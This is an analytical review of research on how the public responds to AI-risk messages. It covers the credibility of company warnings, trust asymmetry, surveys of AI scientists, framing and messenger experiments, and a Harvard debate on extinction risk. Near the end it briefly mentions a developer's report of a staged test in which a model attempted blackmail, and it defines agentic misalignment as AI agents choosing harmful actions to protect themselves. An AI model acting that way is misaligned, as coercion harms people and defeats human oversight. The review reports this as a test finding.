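How much a warning should change a listener's estimate of the danger depends on how much more likely the warning is if the danger is real than if it isn't. The expert's warning is four times as likely if the danger is real, and the publicity-seeking company's is only a third more likely. Reassurance from a company that reassures people almost regardless of the facts should barely change the estimate, leaving it at 9%. A warning from the same company would be a statement against its own interest, and so unusual that it should raise the estimate to 25%, close to the figure for the expert's warning.

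Most people don't know which kind of company they are listening to. Suppose a listener starts out thinking that a company is equally likely to seek publicity or to dislike giving warnings. After hearing a warning, the listener should estimate the risk at 14%, close to the 13% for a company known to seek publicity and well below the 25% for one known to dislike giving warnings. Publicity-seekers warn so much more often that the warning itself should raise the listener's confidence that the company is seeking publicity from 50% to 91%.

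Having more companies give the same warning may not help much. Warnings from five publicity-seeking companies would together raise the estimate to about 32%, as much as one independent expert's warning would, but only if each company decided independently whether to warn. A listener who thinks all five want the same publicity should count their warnings as little more than one.

Real listeners don't calculate, and they also hear things the example leaves out, such as the speaker's reasons. The probabilities are the listener's beliefs about the company, and they have their effect even when they are wrong. An honest company still gets the 13% if its audience wrongly thinks it is chasing publicity.

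### A maker's warning, read as advertising

People read the same warnings in both ways. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* stresses that the executives who signed the 2023 statement did so voluntarily, and describes them as baffled that the public believed them. Nicolas Kayser-Bril, a journalist at the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, sees the warnings as a strategy. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (2026), he contrasts AI companies with the cigarette makers who met in New York in December 1953 and agreed to call for more research. He argues that most industries facing damaging evidence and possible regulation have sown doubt, while AI companies flood the public with warnings about future risks.

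If Kayser-Bril is right, the usual test for a self-serving message fails here. Tobacco companies fit the third row of the table, the speaker who always reassures, and people who learned to discount their reassurances might take an industry's warnings as a sign of honesty. His argument bears on how much the warnings should persuade a listener who has no other information, but it doesn't settle whether they are true, since a company can profit from saying something accurate.

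A speaker can make a warning more convincing by doing something that would make little sense if the risk were low, such as holding back a product. But customers may reasonably see even this as advertising. When Anthropic limited access to Mythos, a cybersecurity tool it called too powerful for wide release, Sam Altman, the chief executive of its rival OpenAI, dismissed the decision as "fear-based marketing", according to Fast Company Middle East. OpenAI soon released its own security tool and restricted access to it too.

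Amodei rejects the idea that such warnings are the main reason people dislike AI. Willison (2026) quotes him as calling the public's hostility "fundamentally a crisis of trust", with causes that go back decades and involve governments and the whole technology industry. He thinks upbeat marketing won't fix it, because people have heard so often that AI will cure cancer that most now think the claim is deceptive. This diagnosis serves Amodei's interests because it clears him of blame. But it fits one point in the table, that listeners learn nothing from a promise of a cure if the speaker would make it in any case.

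### Why lost trust is slow to return

The psychologist Paul Slovic made trust central to the study of risk. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993), he argued that disputes over hazards such as nuclear power come from distrust, which experts had mistaken for public ignorance or irrationality. He called trust asymmetric because it takes far longer to build than to destroy.

Events that destroy trust, such as an accident or a lie, are easy to notice because they happen on a particular day, while good management consists of many days on which nothing goes wrong. Even when people notice both good and bad events, they give the bad ones more weight. They also tend to believe sources of bad news more than sources of good news. Distrust reinforces itself, because people who distrust an organisation avoid contact that might change their minds and interpret what they hear about it with suspicion.

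In a study that Slovic drew on, college students rated how much 45 invented news stories about a local nuclear power plant would raise or lower their trust in its managers. Stories of cover-ups and falsified records lowered trust a lot, while stories of careful training and clean inspections raised it only a little. One story did raise trust a good deal, in which a board of local citizens and environmentalists received the legal power to shut the plant down. Giving outsiders the power to stop the managers raised trust more than the managers' own good behaviour did, and explanations from the managers could not have replaced that power.

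Later work qualified the asymmetry. *New Information and Social Trust* (Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues, 2002) reports two surveys on the nuclear power and food industries that compared people who already trusted the industry with people who didn't. The distrustful group trusted the industry less than the other group did after both bad and good news, and in the nuclear survey they also judged the good news to be less good. Trust can therefore be robust when a company already has it, but distrust persists in the same way, so a distrusted company gets less credit for its successes.

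Most AI developers are in the second position, at least in the United States, where only a minority trust the leaders of these companies more than a little. Cvetkovich and colleagues suggest one explanation for why these attitudes persist, the Salient Value Similarity model, which holds that people trust an organisation when they think it shares the values that matter to them in the case at hand. Under this model, an AI company that publishes more evidence of its technical skill would not address its critics' doubts about its values.

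### How Americans rate AI scientists

The best American data come from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania. For *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (2025), Walter, Ophir and colleagues asked randomly selected panels of about 1,500 to 1,700 adults to rate scientists on 13 qualities, on a scale from 1 to 5. They asked about AI scientists and scientists in general in February 2024 and February 2025, and about climate scientists in November 2023. The table gives the average scores for six of the qualities. A higher score is always more favourable, so a low score on unintended consequences means people think the scientists' work causes them.

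| Quality | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Cutting corners | 2.80 | 2.91 | 3.12 |
| Benefit people like me | 3.34 | 3.88 | 3.29 |

AI scientists come close to the others on competence. They fall far behind on the qualities that Slovic and Cvetkovich would have pointed to.

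Walter and colleagues attribute the overall difference to prudence, and in particular to the belief that AI science has unintended consequences. AI scientists received their lowest score on that item, but it is less clear that it drives the gap. They score 0.66 lower than climate scientists on unintended consequences, but also 0.65 lower on trustworthiness and 0.64 lower on shared values. The largest of the 13 gaps between AI scientists and scientists in general is on trustworthiness. On cutting corners, which also belongs to prudence, AI scientists do only slightly worse than scientists in general, so "careless" would be a poor summary of how the public sees them. People seem to think that AI scientists are able, but that they want different things from ordinary people and won't be able to control the results of their work.

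University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found the same concern in July 2026. In the survey, 69.5% of Americans said that using AI in science and technology will have harmful unintended outcomes, while 51.7% expected valuable ones. But 52.1% supported industry funding for AI research, which means that many people who expect harm still support this funding.

Scores for AI scientists did not improve between 2024 and 2025, although more people were using AI, which suggests that familiarity alone won't reduce the distrust. Politics explained very little of it. In 2025 the gap between liberals and conservatives was 0.28 points for AI scientists, compared with 0.85 for scientists in general and 1.32 for climate scientists, so a warning from an AI scientist would meet much the same doubts on the left as on the right.

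Walter and colleagues asked about AI scientists, a term that covers both university researchers and employees of OpenAI. Company executives would probably score lower on honesty. The survey also measures what people think of a group, and it would take an experiment to find out whether that opinion changes the effect of a message.

### Experiments that change the name on a message

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025, published by the labour research institute IZA) reports an experiment on messages about AI's effect on the environment. The three economists recruited 2,142 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and randomly divided them into five groups. Two groups read that AI could cut the energy that buildings use by up to 40% when combined with good policy and clean power. Two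 read that AI could use as much electricity as a whole country, such as Ireland if it were put into every Google search. In each pair, one group's text cited a scientist or a scientific study and the other's cited a news article. The fifth group read nothing.

Everyone then rated AI's environmental impact from −100 (negative) to +100 (positive). The group that read nothing averaged 8.5. The favourable text raised the rating by 20.4 points when it cited a scientific study and 20.7 when it cited the news. The unfavourable text lowered it by 28.4 points with the scientist and 30.4 with the news. What the text said made a large difference, and who said it made practically none. Only one of the many outcomes depended on the messenger, a preference for refrigerators with AI, and with that many comparisons one such result could easily arise by chance. (A sentence in the authors' discussion seems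 to say that the messenger did matter. It conflicts with their own results and has probably lost a "not".)

The favourable text also raised support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15 points, and the unfavourable one raised support for regulating AI companies by about 5. The second result becomes uncertain if the analysis leaves out background characteristics. Although the unfavourable text dealt only with energy, people who read it also rated AI's effect on humanity about 10 points lower.

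The messenger made no visible difference to how far the text moved people, which is surprising because participants trusted scientists much more than news media. Before anyone read a text, the control group, which received none, rated its trust in information from scientists at 74 out of 100 and from news media at 47. Judging from the standard errors, the experiment could have missed a difference between messengers of up to about 7 points, which is still small compared with the effect of the text.

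A second experiment supports the same conclusion. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message about a public policy. The message was credited to a human policy expert, credited to an AI model trained in policy, or left unlabelled (PsyPost, *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages*). The researchers chose less polarising policies so that participants would be open to persuasion. Telling people that an AI wrote the message did not make it less persuasive.

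Neither experiment included an AI company as the speaker, but one Chinese experiment did. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes a study of 635 adults in April 2026. Each participant looked at an invented post from Weibo, a Chinese social network, for 40 seconds. The post described an AI risk that was either visible or invisible, and credited it to one of six sources: an AI, scientists, the government, AI companies, traditional media or popular science influencers. Participants rated their trust in AI and in science before and after seeing the post, and also rated the post's credibility and their fear of AI.

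Zhang posted the raw data in June 2026 without the findings, so the answer for AI companies is still unknown. Each source had only about 106 participants, so the study can reliably detect a difference between two sources only if it is roughly 0.4 standard deviations or more, which is large for a single post. If Zhang finds no difference between AI companies and scientists, a moderate one could still exist. A result from China, where people are much more optimistic about AI, also would not carry over directly to Americans.

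### When the name counts and when it doesn't

The 1951 and 1978 experiments suggest that the speaker matters a great deal, while the recent ones suggest that the speaker hardly matters. Part of the reason for the difference may be how closely people read. Chaiken (1980), one of the three researchers behind the mayoral experiment, distinguished between working through a message's arguments in detail and relying on a simple rule, such as that experts are usually right. Wood, drawing on Chaiken's ideas, expected people to rely on what they know about the speaker when the topic doesn't involve them much and their opinion has no consequences. In most theories of persuasion, the speaker counts for more when people have little ability or motivation to think, according to *The Effects of Source Credibility in the Presence or Absence of Prior Attitudes* (Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, 2010).

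If so, survey experiments understate the speaker's effect in daily life, where someone may see only a headline such as "AI boss warns of catastrophe", and half of what they learn is who is speaking.

But attention can't be the whole explanation. Hovland and Weiss told their students to read carefully, and the students scored above 80% on the quiz, but the named source still made a large difference.

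The choice of speakers probably matters more. A reader in 1951 had an obvious reason to think that *Pravda* would mislead Americans about submarines. The journalist in Brodeur and colleagues' study had no such motive and was reporting research, so a reader who distrusts the news could still believe the scientists behind it. Gallegos and colleagues presented both the human and the AI as experts with nothing to gain from the policy. The evidence that the speaker hardly matters therefore comes from studies of speakers with no obvious stake, while the experiments that found an effect included some speakers with a reason to distort the truth. An AI company talking about AI also has such a reason, so its name would probably change the effect of a message more than the recent experiments suggest, even if the content still mattered more.

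That conclusion is an inference from old and small studies. A direct test would attribute the same warning to an AI company, a university scientist or no one. Hovland and Weiss had no unsigned version, so they couldn't tell whether a trusted source had made the message more persuasive or a distrusted one had made it less so. If the company's warning raised concern more than the unsigned one, people would be treating it as a statement against the company's interest. If it raised concern less, they would be treating it as advertising. These two reactions could also cancel out, so the researchers would have to ask participants why they thought the company had issued the warning. Detecting a difference of three percentage points between two speakers, on a question that splits people about evenly, takes roughly 4,400 people per speaker, about ten times as many as Brodeur and colleagues had.

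## What the message says: catastrophe, present harms or benefits

A company that talks to the public about AI can describe how AI may help doctors, how people already use it to spread false information, or how humanity might lose control of it. Researchers call choosing which side of an issue to emphasize "framing", and a company can do it without saying anything untrue.

Political psychologists often model an opinion as a weighted sum:

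opinion = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ + …

Each v is how good or bad a person thinks one aspect of AI is. Each w is how much that aspect counts when the person forms an opinion, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose someone rates AI's medical uses at +3, its effect on jobs at −2 and its risk of catastrophe at −4, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The opinion comes to +0.1, or about neutral. A message about catastrophe then raises the weight on catastrophe to 0.4, which leaves 0.35 for medicine and 0.25 for jobs. The opinion falls to −1.05, although this person thinks exactly what they thought before about medicine, jobs and catastrophe. (The numbers are invented.)

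Total attention is fixed in this model, so catastrophe can gain weight only if something else loses it. Some critics of the AI industry think public debate works the same way. They argue that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography, and that this suits the companies.

### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

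Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three survey experiments with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific in 2024. They surveyed 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Each participant saw either five news headlines with their opening lines or no headlines. Each set of headlines covered one subject, either existential risk, present harms or benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the sets would differ in subject but not in tone.

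Everyone in February then rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" various catastrophes, present harms and benefits. Hoes and Gilardi later realised that this question, which they call capability, mixes up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be. In May they replaced it with two questions, about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. In June they asked all three questions.

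The catastrophe headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June, on a 1-to-5 scale. In June the researchers also asked the question on a 1-to-10 scale, and ratings rose by 0.31 points. After correcting for the number of tests they ran, they could not rule out chance for that last result. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and if all were false, about three would have passed the usual 5% test by luck.

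The same headlines had no consistent effect on views of present harms:

- **February.** The capability rating for present harms rose by 0.18 points out of 5, so the headlines made people slightly more worried about both kinds of risk.
- **May.** The rated impact of present harms fell by 0.42 points out of 10. This is the only sign of distraction in the three experiments, and after correction it just misses the usual threshold (p = 0.051). The rated likelihood of present harms rose by 0.36, which could be chance.
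- **June.** Impact rose by 0.11 and likelihood by 0.07, and neither change is distinguishable from zero.

The June figures are the best evidence against distraction. A calculation from the reported p-values suggests that a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely for either question. The May and June results for impact differ by more than chance would usually produce, possibly because half of the May participants were British or because each May participant rated one statement about present harms while the June participants rated several.

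Regardless of what they had read, participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophes, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two as about equal.

However, Hoes and Gilardi had people rate each risk separately, so a participant could raise one rating without lowering another. People's total worry doesn't seem to be fixed when a survey lets them worry about everything, but newspaper space, research money and legislators' time are much closer to fixed. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI systems as human, accepts that the result counts against distraction in individual minds, but says it leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes also said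 only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

The rise in concern about catastrophe is also narrower than it sounds. The effects Hoes and Gilardi report for it are on how capable people think AI is of causing a catastrophe, and people can raise that estimate without worrying about it.

An earlier study of American and Dutch audiences, outlined in *Paper Summary*, instead asked participants to list and rank the events they thought could cause human extinction in the next century, and to estimate the probability, before and after seeing a media item about AI. The researchers counted the item as effective if a participant moved AI up the list or added it. Media items were often effective by that standard, and more often with women and people with degrees. But a person who has just read about AI and extinction will think of AI when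 asked about extinction, so the ranking may partly measure short-term memory.

### One article for AI and one against

A company can usually say more than fits in a headline. In May 2024, American researchers gave a short definition of AI to 3,165 adults, matched to the census on age, sex, education, region and race. Some read only the definition, while others also read an invented news article of about 400 words on either AI's benefits or its risks. Both articles covered the same subjects, including jobs, medicine, policing and schools. For instance, the favourable article promised lessons tailored to each pupil, and the unfavourable one warned that pupils might never learn to write.

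Everyone then answered on scales from 1 to 7. The table gives the differences from the people who read only the definition.

| Question | After the benefits article | After the risks article |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of AI on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Benefits outweigh risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Support for developing AI further | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | no clear change | +0.21 |
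| Science solves problems more than it creates them | no clear change | −0.22 |
| Scientists should understand the problems before releasing more AI | no clear change | +0.31 |

(The published text gives identical figures for the second and third rows, which may be a copying slip.)

The risks article shifted people's views at least twice as much as the benefits article on every question. That fits Slovic's observation that bad news counts for more than good news, but it could also mean that the researchers wrote a more persuasive article against AI than for it. Because they used only one article on each side, we can't tell which explanation is right.

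The experiment also screened its groups differently. The researchers ended the survey for anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the comparison group had no article to read. That group ended up with 1,330 people, against 829 for the benefits article and 877 for the risks article. If the researchers assigned people in equal numbers, they lost more than a third of those who got an article, and the rest were probably more patient or more interested than the comparison group. Comparing the two article groups with each other is safer because both shrank by about the same amount. Those two groups ended up 1.2 points apart on AI's effect on daily life, which is a large difference for a 400-word article.

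Much shorter texts have much less effect. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, a 2021 research note, tested two single sentences in a national survey: a hopeful one, that AI could solve many of the world's problems, and a frightening one, the "Pandora's box" frame, that it could end humanity. Support for developing AI was 59% after the hopeful sentence, 55% after the frightening one and 58% with neither. Some versions also included pictures of virtual assistants, household robots or menacing film robots, which made no difference.

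The benefits article did not weaken support for regulation, although the researchers had predicted it would. But in Brodeur and colleagues' experiment on AI and the environment, discussed in the last section, the favourable text did weaken support. Whether good news about AI makes people want fewer rules seems to depend on the kind of good news, and developers have an obvious commercial interest in whether it does.

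### The themes that campaigners tested

People who campaign on AI risk have their own reason to study framing, because they want voters to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have failed to produce a public movement and that campaigners should talk about jobs and children. The four authors work for advocacy and communication groups (the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations) and start from the position that the public needs mobilising. They believe AI could cause human extinction, so they had no wish to see warnings about it fail. But the Seismic Foundation had already identified jobs and relationships as promising themes in an earlier report, and the paper presents its new test as validation.

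The survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. It used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages picked at random and chose the most and least compelling.

The simplest way to score a message is:

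score = (times chosen most compelling − times chosen least compelling) ÷ times shown

A score of +1 means people always chose the message as the best of the four, and −1 means they always chose it as the worst. Random choices would give every message a score of about 0.

Messages about jobs had the highest average, followed closely by those about children, which had the most consistent results across the theme's three messages. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

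This method only ranks the messages against each other. Every question makes participants pick one best and one worst message, so the picks cancel out across the 18 messages, however frightening people find them overall. One message can score higher only if another scores lower. A message about extinction could convince every participant and still finish last if the others, such as the one about jobs, felt more relevant to their lives.

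The test also didn't measure how likely people thought extinction was, before or after reading, so a low score can't show that the messages failed to change anyone's mind. Nor did it measure actions such as signing a petition or calling a representative. The researchers wanted to know which messages would lead people to act, but they asked which were compelling, and their own focus groups suggest that people can find a message compelling without acting on it. People in the groups cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw losing one to AI as a political issue, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

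With only three messages per theme, one weak message can also lower the score for a whole theme. Mental health scored poorly because of a single message, about a chatbot therapist that left someone doubting what was real, while the other two averaged about zero. Existential risk might also have scored better with different messages. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a slower way of developing messages. Its researchers listed the tasks the message had to perform, wrote candidate metaphors and values, and refined them through short interviews, focus groups and national survey experiments with 8,255 people in all.

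The middling result for weapons of mass destruction deserves more attention. Catastrophic misuse is one of the risks of advanced AI, and people seem to grasp it more easily than the risk of AI acting on its own. Similarly, in the September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, more people worried about humans using AI to do harm than about autonomous agents. A company that wanted to explain large-scale danger might do better to start with the harm a person could do with its product.

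### Human-like wording and the "Doomsday" packet

Developers write that their models think, understand and decide. Critics object that such language makes people expect too much of AI and fear it for the wrong reasons. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Between January and May 2026 they recruited Americans with no background in computer science, and kept 815 who passed a quiz on what they had read.

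Each participant answered questions about AI, read a packet of seven or eight pages and answered questions again. Four of the packets contained explanatory articles, either about large language models (the systems behind chatbots) or about the recommendation systems that shops and video sites use. The articles on each subject came in two versions with the same content but different wording. For example, according to one version of a passage, nobody fully understood how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while according to the other, nobody fully understood the mechanisms behind them.

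The wording made almost no difference. Hou and colleagues compared the two versions with Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can provide evidence that an effect is absent or very small. When they combined the two subjects, the evidence favoured "no difference" on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other, whether AI will match human teachers. They point out that a single session can't rule out a gradual effect from years of such language. The result also doesn't cover every setting. A German experiment with 862 people found that machine-like wording in a news article slightly raised trust in AI.

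The researchers included a fifth packet, which they called "Doomsday", to check that reading could change people's views at all. It contained three published texts on serious risks from AI and had 97 readers. On a five-point scale, their rating of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40 points and their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32. The result for loss of human control, the outcome closest to existential risk, was inconclusive.

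That last result looks different when compared with the results for the other packets. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about control before and after the reading, to avoid repeating themselves, and the later ones were harder to agree with. Beforehand, participants judged statements such as "AI systems are able to influence people's opinions and decisions". Afterwards, they judged whether people might be unable to turn advanced AI off. Agreement therefore fell in every group, by about 0.35 points among people who had read about language models and 0.72 among people who had read about recommendation systems, but only by 0.14 among the Doomsday readers. The Doomsday readers thus ended up more worried about losing control than the others did. Hou and colleagues did not test this comparison, and with 97 readers it is only suggestive.

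The other two effects are larger in the same comparison. Readers of the four ordinary packets became slightly more positive about AI's effect on society and about safety testing, so the Doomsday readers ended about half a point below them on both.

Dividing each effect by the width of its scale allows a rough comparison across experiments. The figures for Hou and colleagues compare the Doomsday readers with everyone else.

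| Experiment | What people read | What they rated | Effect in points | Share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi, February 2024 | Five catastrophe headlines | AI's capability to cause catastrophe | +0.28 | 7% |
| Hoes and Gilardi, June 2024 | Five catastrophe headlines | AI's capability to cause catastrophe | +0.25 | 6% |
| Invented articles, May 2024 | One article on benefits | AI's effect on daily life | +0.40 | 7% |
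| Invented articles, May 2024 | One article on risks | AI's effect on daily life | −0.80 | 13% |
| Hou and colleagues, 2026 | "Doomsday" packet | AI's effect on society | −0.50 | 13% |

People's overall opinion of AI changed about twice as much as their belief about catastrophe. Part of the reason may be that full articles have more effect than headlines, though seven-page texts had no more effect than 400-word ones.

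### Is extinction too hard to think about?

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction fail. People avoid thinking about their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they have trouble with dangers unconnected to their own lives. Because these are claims about the human mind, they should also hold outside the MaxDiff test.

The claim about death comes from terror management theory, which holds that a reminder of death makes people anxious, and that they protect themselves by clinging to what they already believe and dismissing the message. If so, headlines about catastrophe should not raise concern about it, but in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments they did.

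Experiments like these can miss one kind of avoidance, because people at home can scroll past a message. But polls don't show the public refusing to think about extinction either. In 2023, 46% of American adults told YouGov that they were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that there was no strong evidence of growing public concern about existential risk, but that is now out of date for part of the public. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern rose among liberals from 42% in 2023 to 61% by September 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. Fear of death can't explain why only liberals became more concerned, since people in both groups face death.

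Trippenbach and colleagues discuss a case that is awkward for their argument, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which showed the aftermath of a nuclear war and is usually credited with changing opinion. They reply that viewers could already picture nuclear destruction, because they had seen photographs of Hiroshima and many had lived through the Second World War. Their explanation may be right, but it would imply that the reminder of death was not what mattered, since the film was full of death and people still engaged with it.

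People tend to underestimate exponential growth, an error called exponential growth bias. Something that doubles every year grows to 1,024 times its size in ten years, but a person who sees it go from 1 to 2 and expects the same increase each year will predict 11. This bias could help explain why the American public expects much less of AI by 2030 than Anthropic's staff do. It doesn't explain the MaxDiff ranking, because jobs came first and warnings about jobs depend on the same rapid progress. None of the experiments varied how a message described growth, so they don't test the idea directly.

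The third explanation, that people need a personal reference point, fits the evidence much better. It predicts that messages about jobs and children will outperform messages about extinction, and they did. It also fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people thought present harms more likely than catastrophe. In a 2026 YouGov survey, 84% of Americans were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 79% about its effect on children's development, while 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race. Jain argues that danger from AI stays theoretical for voters until they see it in their own lives. In the same poll, voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI.

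Even so, most Americans in the Quinnipiac poll were concerned about a threat to human survival, though hardly any of them can have experienced one. Personal reference seems to affect how high people rank an issue, and perhaps whether they act on it, more than whether they believe in the danger. This would also explain why so few of Jain's voters who thought extinction was likely ranked AI among their top issues.

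The MaxDiff result therefore has different implications for campaigners and educators. A campaigner who needs signatures next month has good reason to talk about jobs, but a developer that wants the public to understand loss of control would end up teaching people about something else if it followed the same ranking.

### If a developer signed the message

Almost none of these texts came from an AI company. Hoes and Gilardi used news headlines, the researchers who tested the two articles wrote them as news, and Trippenbach and colleagues tested campaign messages. Only the packets that Hou and colleagues used included texts from AI companies. One of the three Doomsday texts was Anthropic's first-person report on the staged blackmail test and on agentic misalignment (AI agents choosing harmful actions to protect themselves or their goals). The other two were a paper on catastrophic risks from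 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and a *New York Times* article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google. The packets on language models included OpenAI's announcement of its o1-preview model.

In a randomised experiment, people read developers' own words, and their views moved in the expected direction. The Doomsday readers became gloomier. Readers of the packets with OpenAI's announcement became slightly more positive about AI's effect on society, by 0.13 points, although that could be chance after correcting for the number of outcomes. Each developer's text came bundled with two others, and Hou and colleagues did not vary the packets in a way that could separate their effects, so Anthropic's report might explain most of the change in its readers' views or none of it.

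The result most likely to carry over is that human-like wording has little effect. Hou and colleagues edited OpenAI's announcement and everything else in those packets, and readers of the two versions responded in much the same way. A developer probably can't calm the public by writing "the model outputs an answer" instead of "the model answers".

Catastrophe messages would probably still raise concern about catastrophe if a developer signed them, but nobody knows by how much. In earlier experiments, the speaker mattered most when people saw a motive to mislead, and many people see one here. In the Seismic Foundation's survey of five countries, 42% thought AI developers don't have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they do. Hoes and Gilardi's result on distraction needs the same caution, because critics say that *companies* talk about extinction to draw attention away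 from the harm they do now. People who read a newspaper-style headline had no reason to suspect that, but people who read the same words from a company might.

Messages about AI's benefits should lose the most persuasive power when they come from a developer. The benefits article shifted people's views at most half as much as the risks article, even though it looked like ordinary journalism, and a company praising its own product would have less credibility. Such messages could still have some effect, because CBS News found that Americans were optimistic about scientific advances from AI while they worried about jobs. However, people already expect developers to promise those advances.

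The ranking of themes is the finding that developers can least safely apply to their own messages. A warning that AI will take people's jobs may be compelling when it comes from a campaigner but infuriate people when it comes from the company selling the software. A developer that followed the ranking would lead with the two subjects for which people are most likely to blame it.

Readers of the Doomsday packet lost confidence in safety testing. This matters most to developers, because they publish reports such as Anthropic's partly to show that they test their models. One test caught a model attempting blackmail, and readers could take that as proof that testing works, or as proof that the models are dangerous and no test will catch everything. The Doomsday readers leaned toward the second view. The public also sees far more than one packet. Someone who follows Anthropic or OpenAI may read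 a warning one day and a product launch the next, and can reasonably use either to discount the other.

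## Discussion instead of one-way messages

In most of the experiments so far, people read a text and then filled in a questionnaire. They couldn't ask the writer questions or object that the text didn't address their concerns. Critics of the deficit model proposed the engagement model instead, in which members of the public question experts and reply to them, and discuss competing arguments with one another. The organisation that runs the discussion should also listen, and may change its own plans as a result.

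Supporters of engagement expect it to work better than one-way messages because experts who take questions learn which doubts people have. People can also watch a speaker respond to a rival, which may help them judge the speaker's honesty better than a prepared statement would. An organisation that acts on what it hears also gives people some power over it, and that raised trust most in the study of nuclear plant managers that Slovic drew on.

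A well-developed version is deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised in the 1980s. *DeliberationBench* (2026), a paper on how chatbots influence opinion, describes the steps. Organisers poll a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials that others have checked, and bring them together in small groups. The groups question experts who disagree with each other, and the organisers then poll everyone again. Average opinions often change substantially, and participants know more afterwards. Political opponents can also move closer together on complex policy questions, though not on issues that mainly symbolise people's identities.

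Discussion takes a lot of time. According to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, 40 randomly selected residents of Snohomish County, Washington, spent more than 1,000 hours, or about 25 hours each, over three weekends advising their local government on its use of AI. The largest company forum on AI described below had 1,545 participants. Repeating it every weekend for ten years would reach about 800,000 people, fewer than one in 400 Americans.

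### An evening at Harvard

The most direct evidence on discussing existential risk comes from a public event at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes on why sufficiently advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist and science educator, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models may be better able to interpret human values because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

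Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, reported anonymous surveys taken before and after the event. Attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%.

The median makes the change look bigger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and the median moved up one, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The average rose only about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who could be matched across both surveys, 54 gave the same answer twice, 29 went up and 6 went down.

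| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(One more person had heard nothing about the subject before.)

Newcomers changed their estimates most, as expected if the arguments were new to them. They also became much more confident in their estimates. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts' estimates fell because experts were better able to appreciate the counterarguments, but two people account for that fall. The survey also asked about familiarity only after the event, when hearing unfamiliar arguments might have led people to rate their earlier knowledge lower.

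The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Their median estimate beforehand was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023, so the event is weak evidence about people who would not have come. About half of the roughly 180 attendees are missing from the matched results, and anyone who left early in annoyance would be among them.

There was no control group. The main problem is that people who had just listened to Soares may have felt they should give a higher number, even anonymously. News from outside is unlikely to have changed many minds in about an hour. Without a second group that heard only the talk, the result can't support the claim that discussion works better than a lecture. Nobody asked the audience again weeks later.

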